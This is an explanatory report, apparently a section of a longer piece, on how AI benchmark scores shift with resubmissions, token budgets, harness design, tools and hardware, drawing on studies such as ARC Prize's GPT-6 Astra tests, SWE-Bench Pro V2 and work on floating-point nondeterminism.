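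Allowing repeated submissions makes a large difference. Between the first submission and the best one, the average score rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so the researchers counted an answer as right if it reached the median score.) On three of the benchmarks, three or four submissions were enough for 90% of the gain. SWE-Bench Pro scores can rise 14 points from resubmission but only 0.3 from a larger budget because the useful resubmissions happen well before the usual budget runs out. A published test that allows only one submission would miss this gain at any budget.

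Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. A model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and guess again. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions for this reason, but short-answer questions still leave some room for guessing. Such feedback is realistic only where something can check the answer, as in hacking, where the attacker can see whether a break-in worked. Doctors and historians usually have nobody to check their answers.

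McFadyen and colleagues also rescored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. The researchers report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they had one. They give no figures for this check, but the resubmission results show that counting only the first submission would lower scores by 5.3 points on FrontierMath, 8.4 on Terminal-Bench, 9.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, and 12.7 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The finding of no fall on SWE-Bench Pro can therefore hold only for last submissions.

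The researchers report that their findings about long runs and parallel attempts held under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks. A user without feedback could therefore get part of the gain, though nobody has yet measured how much across the whole suite.

### One long run or ten short ones

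The researchers compared one run using a full token budget with ten independent runs using a tenth of that budget each, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. They also estimated the total budget at which ten runs start to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs do better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
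| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Short runs do well on questions that a model can answer without tools, because a fresh start may lead it to a different answer. On the other three benchmarks, a model has to explore files or test calculations first, and a short run may end before that work leads to an answer. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten runs of 1 million tokens than with one run of 10 million.

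The HealthBench figure may be too high because a small language model graded the answers, and about one grade in six was too high by more than 0.2 on a scale where full marks are 1. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a similar share was too low, so the errors cancel on average. But they don't cancel when only the best of ten attempts counts, because a single inflated grade can raise the score. Grading errors are a much smaller problem on Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against two stronger models.

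### How a smooth curve produces a sudden jump

A single run goes from failure to success when it produces its first correct answer. Some runs need more thinking or more attempts than others to get there, so the average score over hundreds of runs rises smoothly as the budget for both grows. A published score is usually only one point on this curve, the average at the limit the tester set.

Suppose a score rises by 12 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, roughly the average rate on FrontierMath. If a tester raised the token limit by a quarter every month, the score would climb steadily by about 1 point each time, whereas a single tenfold increase would add all 12 points at once. Limits do change in such large steps. McFadyen and colleagues list FrontierMath tests by Epoch AI with a limit of 100,000 tokens as late as July 2025, and with 1 million tokens by November.

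The jump can be larger if newer models make better use of long runs. With invented scores for two models released a year apart:

| | Cap of 1 million tokens | Cap of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 25% |
| New model | 30% | 45% |

If the tester raises the cap soon after testing the new model, the published record goes from 20% to 30% over a year and then straight to 45%. At the earlier rate of 10 points a year, that last step equals 1.5 years of progress. With a cap of 10 million tokens throughout, the record would have risen 20 points over the year, from 25% to 45%, without any jump. The low cap hid some of the progress, and raising it made that progress appear all at once. The tester could see this by rerunning the old model at the new cap.

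Published results often lack the details needed to spot such a change. Of 61 published sources reviewed, 42 gave no token budget and 28 did not state the number of submissions allowed.

### What limits the gains?

Each equal gain in score requires multiplying the budget again, so cost rises much faster than the score. ARC Prize currently estimates that running o3 on its 100 semi-private puzzles cost $26 per puzzle in the smaller run and $4,560 in the larger one. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The larger run also exceeded the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit, so only the smaller run's score of 75.7% qualified.

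Those dollar figures are rough because o3 had no public price at the time. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original estimate of $6,677 for the smaller run on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's page now lists $66,772 for the same run, but at the page's latest stated price of $80 per million tokens, the run would cost about $8,900. The ratio between the two runs' costs is more reliable than either dollar figure because it depends only on the number of tokens.

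When prices fall, testers can afford larger budgets and may raise their caps, but models can get stuck before they reach them. In the AI Security Institute's runs without feedback, at least 92% of those on four of the five main benchmarks ended with budget left because the model kept submitting the same answer. On the fifth, Terminal-Bench, about a third of runs used all 10 million tokens. A higher cap might have helped those runs, but the repetitive ones would have needed a different harness, useful feedback or a better model.

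## How far can a harness or tools raise a score?

Changing the harness has raised a single model's score by anywhere from less than 1 point to more than 80. The largest gains came where the old harness left out something the model needed, such as its own earlier reasoning. Harnesses that do the basic jobs well tend to give similar scores, though their costs can differ widely.

### How an ARC-AGI-3 score tripled

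ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, consists of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number that people needed. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and holds back a semi-private set.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's score puzzling because the model had already beaten much longer commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes part of the low score to the official harness.

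On each turn, the harness sent the model the state of the game as text. The model reasoned privately and chose an action, and the harness then deleted the reasoning. On the next turn, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights that had led to those moves, so it had to work out the game again before every move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages, which removed the model's record of its early moves.

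OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that retained the model's reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much output. A model that remembers its conclusions can build on them and spend less time thinking before each action, which explains both changes. In one game, where no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new harness. Its overall score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

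OpenAI gives no score for retained reasoning without compaction, so the separate contribution of each setting is unclear. It also tested only its own model and had an interest in a higher score. But the mechanism is plausible, and ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests.

### ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

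| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
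| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from maximum and high effort respectively, because ARC Prize took the best result from each harness. At maximum effort, the second harness scored 98.6%.

The value of extra reasoning depended heavily on the harness. Astra's scores varied by 45 points across effort levels in the Standard harness, but by only 3 in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter scores were so close to 100% that effort could make little difference, so they can't show whether maximum effort is really worse than high effort.

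The Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort level. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter. This comparison excludes games that Astra solved only with the Provider Adapter.

In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. A model that can't reason privately may write more of its thinking into the notes, which the Standard harness keeps. The difference could also be due to chance, since the table has only one score for each setting.

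Astra's notes probably improved its score in the Standard harness. It recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand it invented for the games, and ARC Prize found these notes denser and more precise than other models' notes. A stronger model can therefore make up for some of the information that a harness does not retain.

### Were the two official harnesses the same?

ARC Prize's September page does not say whether the Standard harness is the one OpenAI tested in July. Both harnesses drop private reasoning and keep visible notes, but OpenAI also says that messages are deleted after 175,000 characters, which the September page does not mention. The technology news site TNW treats GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as a Standard harness score. If ARC Prize changed the harness between July and September, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% includes the effect of that change.

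Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and says TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Of the 92.1-point difference, 54.9 points separate the two models on the official harness, and the other 37.2 come from changing Astra's harness and effort level. This split depends on whether the model or the harness is changed first. To calculate it in the other order, a tester would need to run GPT-5.6 Sol with the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games, and OpenAI's July result covers only the public ones.

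A rise of 55 points with one harness would still be very large. But TNW reports that Astra and the model it replaced both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a broad measure of general ability from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

### Which harness should a benchmark use?

ARC Prize argues that one minimal harness gives every developer's model the same conditions. Its Standard harness supplies all the information a player needs to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize wants to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a person can. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. A simple harness also makes a model's weaknesses easier to see.

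OpenAI replies that such a harness tests its models in a way that nobody should use them. The company trains its models to reason privately before they act, and both ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, keep that reasoning and summarise long conversations. OpenAI recommends using the same settings to compare models. TNW notes that any developer can turn these settings on, so the Provider Adapter results do not depend on secret software.

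A shared harness runs the same code for every model, but it can still favor some of them. If it deletes private reasoning, a model trained to keep its plans there loses more than a model trained to write them out. But if each developer supplies its own harness, a comparison of two models also reflects the two companies' engineering, and each company has a reason to tune its harness to the test.

The right harness depends on what the score is for. To predict what customers can do with a model, a tester needs the harness that customers use. Measuring progress between models requires holding the harness fixed or testing both models in both harnesses. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labeled Standard and Provider Adapter results side by side, so readers can use them for either purpose.

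### What adding or removing tools can do

ARC-AGI-3's official harness provides no tools beyond the game itself. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. Astra wrote software to read the board, model the rules and search for a route. In a maze game with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers could not run code or even use a scratch pad.

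TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, completed every level when run in an Nvidia harness. TNW gives no details of the tools or the games. Completing every level does not guarantee a score of 100%, because the score also depends on the number of actions.

More tools do not always help. Zhang and colleagues report that when the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Pro, though, adding one search tool raised several models' scores by about 2 points, enough to reverse the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5.

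In an extreme case, the harness can account for nearly all of a score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own earlier benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. The language models Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

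The researchers then gave these jobs to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. On one task with duplicate records, all seven models got full marks with the original harness. When the models had to do the work themselves, four still got full marks and GPT-4o scored 40%. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 scored zero, so the original harness had raised their scores from 0% to 100%. The task is artificial and each result covers only five runs, but it shows that a gain from a harness need not reflect any ability of the model.

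### Large gains on other benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues collected more cases in which the model stayed the same and the harness changed. The table lists some of them alongside the ARC-AGI-3 results. ARC-AGI-3 scores are not simple success rates, so converting them to logits gives only a rough sense of scale.

| Benchmark and model | New harness | Before | After | Points | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
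| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | Provider Adapter | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, GPT-5 at medium effort | SWE-agent | 12% | 46% | 34 | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent | 34% | 68% | 34 | 1.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol | Retained reasoning and compaction | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 45.9% | 55.4% | 9.5 | 0.4 |
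| Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4 | Automatically improved harness | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 | 0.4 |

These cases show what can happen, but they are not a fair sample, because Zhang and colleagues chose them to support their argument that harnesses often matter more than models on long tasks. The SWE-bench Pro scores come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a software vendor. There, six leading models in the same harness scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, so moving Opus 4.5 to Claude Code changed its score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six.

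The two rows for SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has only 50 tasks, compare a harness built for software repairs with a general-purpose one. Both rows come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, as do the CORE-Bench results for Opus 4.5. The leaderboard runs many models in at least two harnesses on several benchmarks, usually the general-purpose one and one built for the benchmark.

*Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analysed the cost and accuracy of 18 models using the leaderboard's data. In the strongest cases, a model in a specialised harness matched its accuracy with the general-purpose harness at about one-hundredth of the cost. On a benchmark of scientific programming, the specialised harness consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, it improved some models and made others worse.

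They then tested whether models or harnesses explain more of the variation in scores. They started with a regression that predicted each score, in logits, from the benchmark and the cost of the run. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

That result concerns performance at a given cost. Strong models often cost more to run, so adjusting for cost can remove some of the difference between models. The data also include few harnesses, most of them on only one benchmark, and the specialised ones may work poorly on other tasks. Gundlach and colleagues add that a weaker baseline, such as a harness without tools, would have made the other harnesses look far better.

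### A controlled comparison on GAIA

In leaderboard data, harnesses differ in many ways at once. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) instead ran a planned experiment and registered his predictions before collecting the data. He tested five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. One harness let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a full plan before acting, and the third used the same model as planner, actor and reviewer.

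Starace measured the gap between each model's scores with its best and worst harness. On the easier questions, the gap ranged from 4 points for GPT-5.5 to 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test. On the harder ones, it was 6 points for GPT-5.5, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A software fault had stopped many of the Claude runs, mostly in the two harnesses with a planning step, and those figures count the stopped runs as wrong answers. When the stopped runs are excluded, the gap for Opus on the harder questions doubles to 28 points, while its gap on the easier ones shrinks from 13 points to 3. The 28-point gap is probably closer to the effect of the harness, because a fault in the connection to one provider is weak evidence of how an agent should plan. But excluding the stopped runs may also have changed the mix of questions.

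Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. The data did not support this, since Opus gained the most of the three Claude models on the harder questions. The advantage of separate roles on those questions appeared only for the Claude models. The model's family seems to have mattered more than its general level of ability.

Other features of the experiment make the gaps hard to interpret. The simplest harness had a web browser while the other two had a search tool, so the experiment partly compares tools. Starace also switched off reasoning for every model to control costs, although most people would use these models with reasoning on. A harness that forces a model to plan may help less when the model already plans for itself.

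Chance also inflates the gap between the best and worst of several harnesses. The gap can never be negative, so random error produces one even when the harnesses are equally good. If each score had an independent error of about 3 points, three equally good harnesses would show an average gap of about 5 points. The gaps of 4 and 6 points for GPT-5.5 may therefore mean very little, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 28 points.

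### Studies that find small effects

For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, leaving 642. They then tested three open-weight models in three harnesses. The mini-swe-agent harness gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. PI and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and set no time limit on commands.

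| Model | mini-swe-agent | PI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of harness changed the scores of two of the models by less than 2 points and Inkling's by 7.5. Across all 5,778 runs, the task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in whether a run passed, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs.

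The harness had a clearer effect on token use for one model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in PI and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness.

Scores also varied more across models than across harnesses on the benchmark that *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites. The range across its twelve models was 3.4 times the range across its five harnesses. A larger group usually has a wider range, but if model and harness scores came from the same distribution, the ratio would be only about 1.4. The models therefore probably did differ more than the harnesses.

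A small experiment on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, shows how easily chance can look like a harness effect. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested three models in four harnesses on 15 tasks each. The largest difference was for GPT-4o, which scored 66.7% in one harness and 40.0% in another, a gap of four tasks. Rerunning one of the twelve combinations unchanged raised its score from 73.3% to 86.7%, a gap of two tasks and half the largest harness effect. None of the models showed a statistically significant difference between its best and worst harness, though one harness came last for all three.

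### Why do the studies disagree?

The measured effect of a harness depends first on which harnesses a study includes. Zhang and colleagues compared a deliberately minimal harness, which did not retry failed steps or shorten the context, with one that checked every step and could return to an earlier state. Dan and colleagues compared three working coding agents. Including a harness with a serious defect can make the effect almost arbitrarily large. The large effects are still valid, since ARC-AGI-3's official harness was in real use, but they are gains over a particular starting point.

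The choice of models affects the comparison in the same way. Zhang and colleagues used closely matched models, so differences between models could explain little of the variation in scores. Dan and colleagues included Inkling, which scored well below the other two models. In their table, the variance between the models' average scores is about nine times the variance between the harnesses' averages. Without Inkling, it is about twice as large.

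Dan and colleagues also tested models that had nearly reached the ceiling. The harness changed the odds of success at least as much for Kimi K3 as for Opus 4.5, but Kimi K3's score moved less because it had few failures left to remove. Claude Code added 9.5 points (0.4 logits) to Opus 4.5's score on the original SWE-bench Pro, while Kimi K3's spread was 1.7 points (0.6 logits). The estimate in logits is rough because it depends on about 11 tasks.

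Percentages of variance can mislead even more, because they depend on whether a study analyses average scores or individual runs. Suppose one harness scores 45% and another 55%. That is a large difference on a leaderboard. But each run either passes or fails, and most of the variation among runs has nothing to do with the harness:

variance between harnesses = 0.05² = 0.0025

variance of individual runs = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

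A harness can move a score by 10 points and still account for 1% of the variance in individual runs. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, average scores rose from 53% in the minimal harness to 63% in the fullest one, yet by the same calculation the harness accounts for about 0.7% of the variance and the model for less than 0.1%. Their headline figure, that harnesses produce 7.8 times as much variance as models, is based on average scores. Dan and colleagues' figure of 0.3% is based on individual runs, so it can't show by itself that harnesses are unimportant.

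Even studies of the same data can reach different answers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard data that Gundlach and colleagues had used. It covered nearly 30,000 individual task results, did not adjust for cost, and counted each reasoning setting as a separate model. Across all nine benchmarks, it found that models and harnesses were about equally likely to have the larger overall effect. It also estimated an 84% probability that harnesses varied more than models in which tasks they helped to solve. A new harness can therefore change which tasks a model solves while barely changing its total score.

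Hardy and colleagues also measured how reliably the leaderboard ranks its entries, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, each made up of a model and its harness, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models, depending on the benchmark. The leaderboard can therefore show which system works best without showing which model is best.

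Adding more tasks does little to solve this problem. With an unlimited number of tasks and h harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models would be

reliability = M ÷ (M + F ÷ h)

where M is the variance from lasting differences between models and F is the variance from how well particular models suit particular harnesses. If M and F are equal, a test with one harness can never exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has. With four harnesses the limit rises to 0.8. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would improve the actual model rankings by at most 0.10.

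On this evidence, a new harness is likely to raise a score sharply when the old one removes information or tools that the task requires, the model was trained to use what the new one provides, and the score is far from the ceiling. Swapping one competent harness for another usually changes a score much less, though exceptions such as Inkling are hard to predict. The evidence does not support a general figure for how much harnesses matter relative to models.

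Part of the gain from a developer's harness may come from training. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a company can train a model inside its own harness and then adapt the harness to that model. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code, which would fit this explanation, but the data can't confirm it. If it is right, another company's model would not get that part of the gain by switching to the same harness.

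### Converting a gain into compute or time

A 25-point gain on one benchmark is hard to compare with a 10-point gain on another. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. They applied it to tools, prompting methods, harnesses and other changes that developers can make after the original training.

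Suppose a model scores 40%, a new harness raises its score to 52%, and larger models in the same series gain 20 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The harness is then worth

10^(12 ÷ 20) ≈ 4

times as much training compute. If the larger models gain only 10 points per tenfold increase, the same harness is worth about 16 times as much. The estimate is very sensitive to this rate, which often depends on a few models that also differ in other ways.

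Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that some helped more than a twentyfold increase would. Gundlach and colleagues cite the Davidson estimate for one harness, LATS, as about tenfold. These estimates cover models from 2023 and earlier. They come from published results rather than matched experiments, so differences in prompts, models and test conditions can affect them.

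A more basic limitation of the unit is that it implies a technique has one value, but the same harness can help one model and harm another, as PI did with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. And if larger models would still fail without the technique, for instance because the harness deletes information they need, no amount of extra training compute gives the same result, so the gain has no finite value.

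Cost savings can also be converted into years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a harness that achieves the same accuracy at a hundredth of the cost is worth about two years of progress. At that rate, the halving of Kimi K3's token use on SWE-Bench Pro V2 is worth a little under four months, if cost is proportional to tokens.

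## Can a change of hardware or system software change a score?

Hardware and system software can change a score, but only some of the changes last. Different processors round numbers differently, which can alter a model's answers, but this mostly adds noise to the score. More memory or a faster machine can let a system finish work it would otherwise have to abandon, and that gain lasts as long as the system runs on the better hardware. Software tuned to one test raises the score on that test without speeding up ordinary programs.

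### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so they round after almost every calculation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a different total. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. A processor that adds the two small numbers first gets 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. A processor that first adds 0.0016 to 1 gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

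A model performs billions of calculations for each token. Graphics processing units (GPUs) speed this up by splitting long sums into parts, adding up all the parts at the same time and combining the results. The type and number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests the server handles together) affect how the sums are split, and therefore the order of the additions.

The resulting errors are tiny, and most have no effect on the text. They matter when two next tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up, the same model and prompt gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. A tester using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would expect identical answers from the two set-ups but get different ones.

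The model then continues from whichever word it wrote, so the two answers can diverge and reach different solutions. Yuan and colleagues found that near-ties were common in reasoning models. Those models also write much longer answers, so there are more points at which the answers can diverge. But many of the changes are harmless, since replacing "the" with "that" seldom makes a correct answer wrong.

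### How much do scores vary between machines?

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion weights. They ran each model on all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. Every test used greedy decoding, and they repeated the tests in three number formats. BF16 stores 7 bits of detail for each number, FP16 stores 10 and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23.

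The table shows the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and MATH500 has 500.

| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
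| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The largest figure, about 9 points, is a standard deviation, so the best and worst set-ups differed by more than that. On four GPUs of one type, changing only the batch size gave the first model three scores with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. The best and worst of those three scores must therefore differ by at least 23 points, or seven of the 30 problems.

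Such a large swing says more about the size of the test than about the hardware. If a model had an even chance of solving each of 30 problems, luck alone would give a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) = 0.091, or 9.1 points

For this model, changing the set-up moved the score about as much as a new set of attempts could. In BF16, all 30 of its AIME answers differed between at least two of the 12 set-ups, with the first difference at token 46 on average, while in FP32 none differed.

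Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in which set-ups scored higher. Using more GPUs or smaller batches tended to make the token probabilities less stable, but did not consistently raise or lower accuracy. This is expected of noise, because rounding errors should not systematically favour correct answers.

Noise can still create a false record if someone publishes only the best result. If the standard deviation is 9 points, the best of 12 scores would on average be about 15 points above the model's true level. On MATH500, where the standard deviation is 1 point, it would be less than 2 points above.

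Averaging many attempts removes most of the variation between set-ups. When Yuan and colleagues let the models choose tokens with some randomness and averaged 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the first model's score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across set-ups. With 64 attempts, it fell to 0.4 points. The standard deviation for FP32 with 64 attempts was slightly higher, at 0.7 points, which suggests that random sampling by then mattered more than the number format.

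Full FP32 needs roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a method that uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. Another remedy is to make the order of additions independent of the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that does this but makes the main calculations about 20% slower. The software gives identical results on one type of GPU, but results can still differ between types.

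Yuan and colleagues did not test models with more than 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect on the largest models is uncertain. Scores on large agentic benchmarks also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Rounding is only one possible cause of this variation, but the variation is large enough that a 2- or 3-point increase in a single run on a new machine does not establish a real gain.

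### When an agent runs out of memory or time

Anthropic found that the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without resource limits. It ran the experiment after finding that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults on its machines, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had treated that amount as both a guarantee and a hard limit, so its system shut down any task whose memory use exceeded it, even briefly. The leaderboard's provider allowed temporary excesses. Anthropic then tested six levels of resources, from its original strict limit to no limit, with the same model, harness and tasks.

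Going from the strict limit to three times the recommended resources cut machine faults from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in score could have been due to chance. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Then removing the limit cut faults by another 1.6 percentage points, and the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided fault had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise.

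Anthropic attributes the gain from extra memory to methods that need a lot of it, such as installing large software packages, starting many processes at once or running heavy test suites. An agent that writes lean code gains little from the extra memory, while one that relies on large packages can gain a lot. The strict memory limit therefore changed which skills the benchmark measured.

A gain from added memory is real for anyone who runs the agent on a machine with ample memory, and it should reappear whenever a tester repeats the comparison. It happens only once, because adding memory has no further effect when runs no longer fail for lack of it. A chart of scores would therefore show a single step up to a new level.

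The size of the shift depends on the tasks. Anthropic also gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench tasks, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by only 1.54 points. SWE-bench tasks need less memory than many Terminal-Bench tasks. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their machines.

Time limits work in a similar way, but there is little evidence about them. Anthropic reports that they affect scores in some configurations but gives no figure. Its staff have also noticed that success rates change with the time of day, though they have not measured this effect. It probably occurs because busy servers reply more slowly, so an agent completes fewer steps before the deadline.

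Hardware problems sometimes change which tasks are counted in a score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the test machines. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. A developer who later fixed the machines could report a change of a few points with the same model.

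### What happened when chess testers bought new computers?

Computer chess offers a much longer record of hardware upgrades. From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played chess programs against one another on standard machines and published their ratings. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* lists a fixed time limit of 40 moves in two hours, then 20 moves an hour. A faster machine can examine more positions in that time, so the same program plays better.

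The list uses Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts the result:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Elo is a logit scale, with about 174 points to one logit, so jumps in chess ratings are easier to compare across decades than jumps in benchmark percentages.

The top year-end chess AI rating rose from 2935 in 2007 to 3238 in 2008. It had been rising by about 57 points a year since 1984, so this one-year gain of 303 points equalled just over five years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts it as a four-year discontinuity, which is short of the ten-year threshold but notable in an otherwise regular series.

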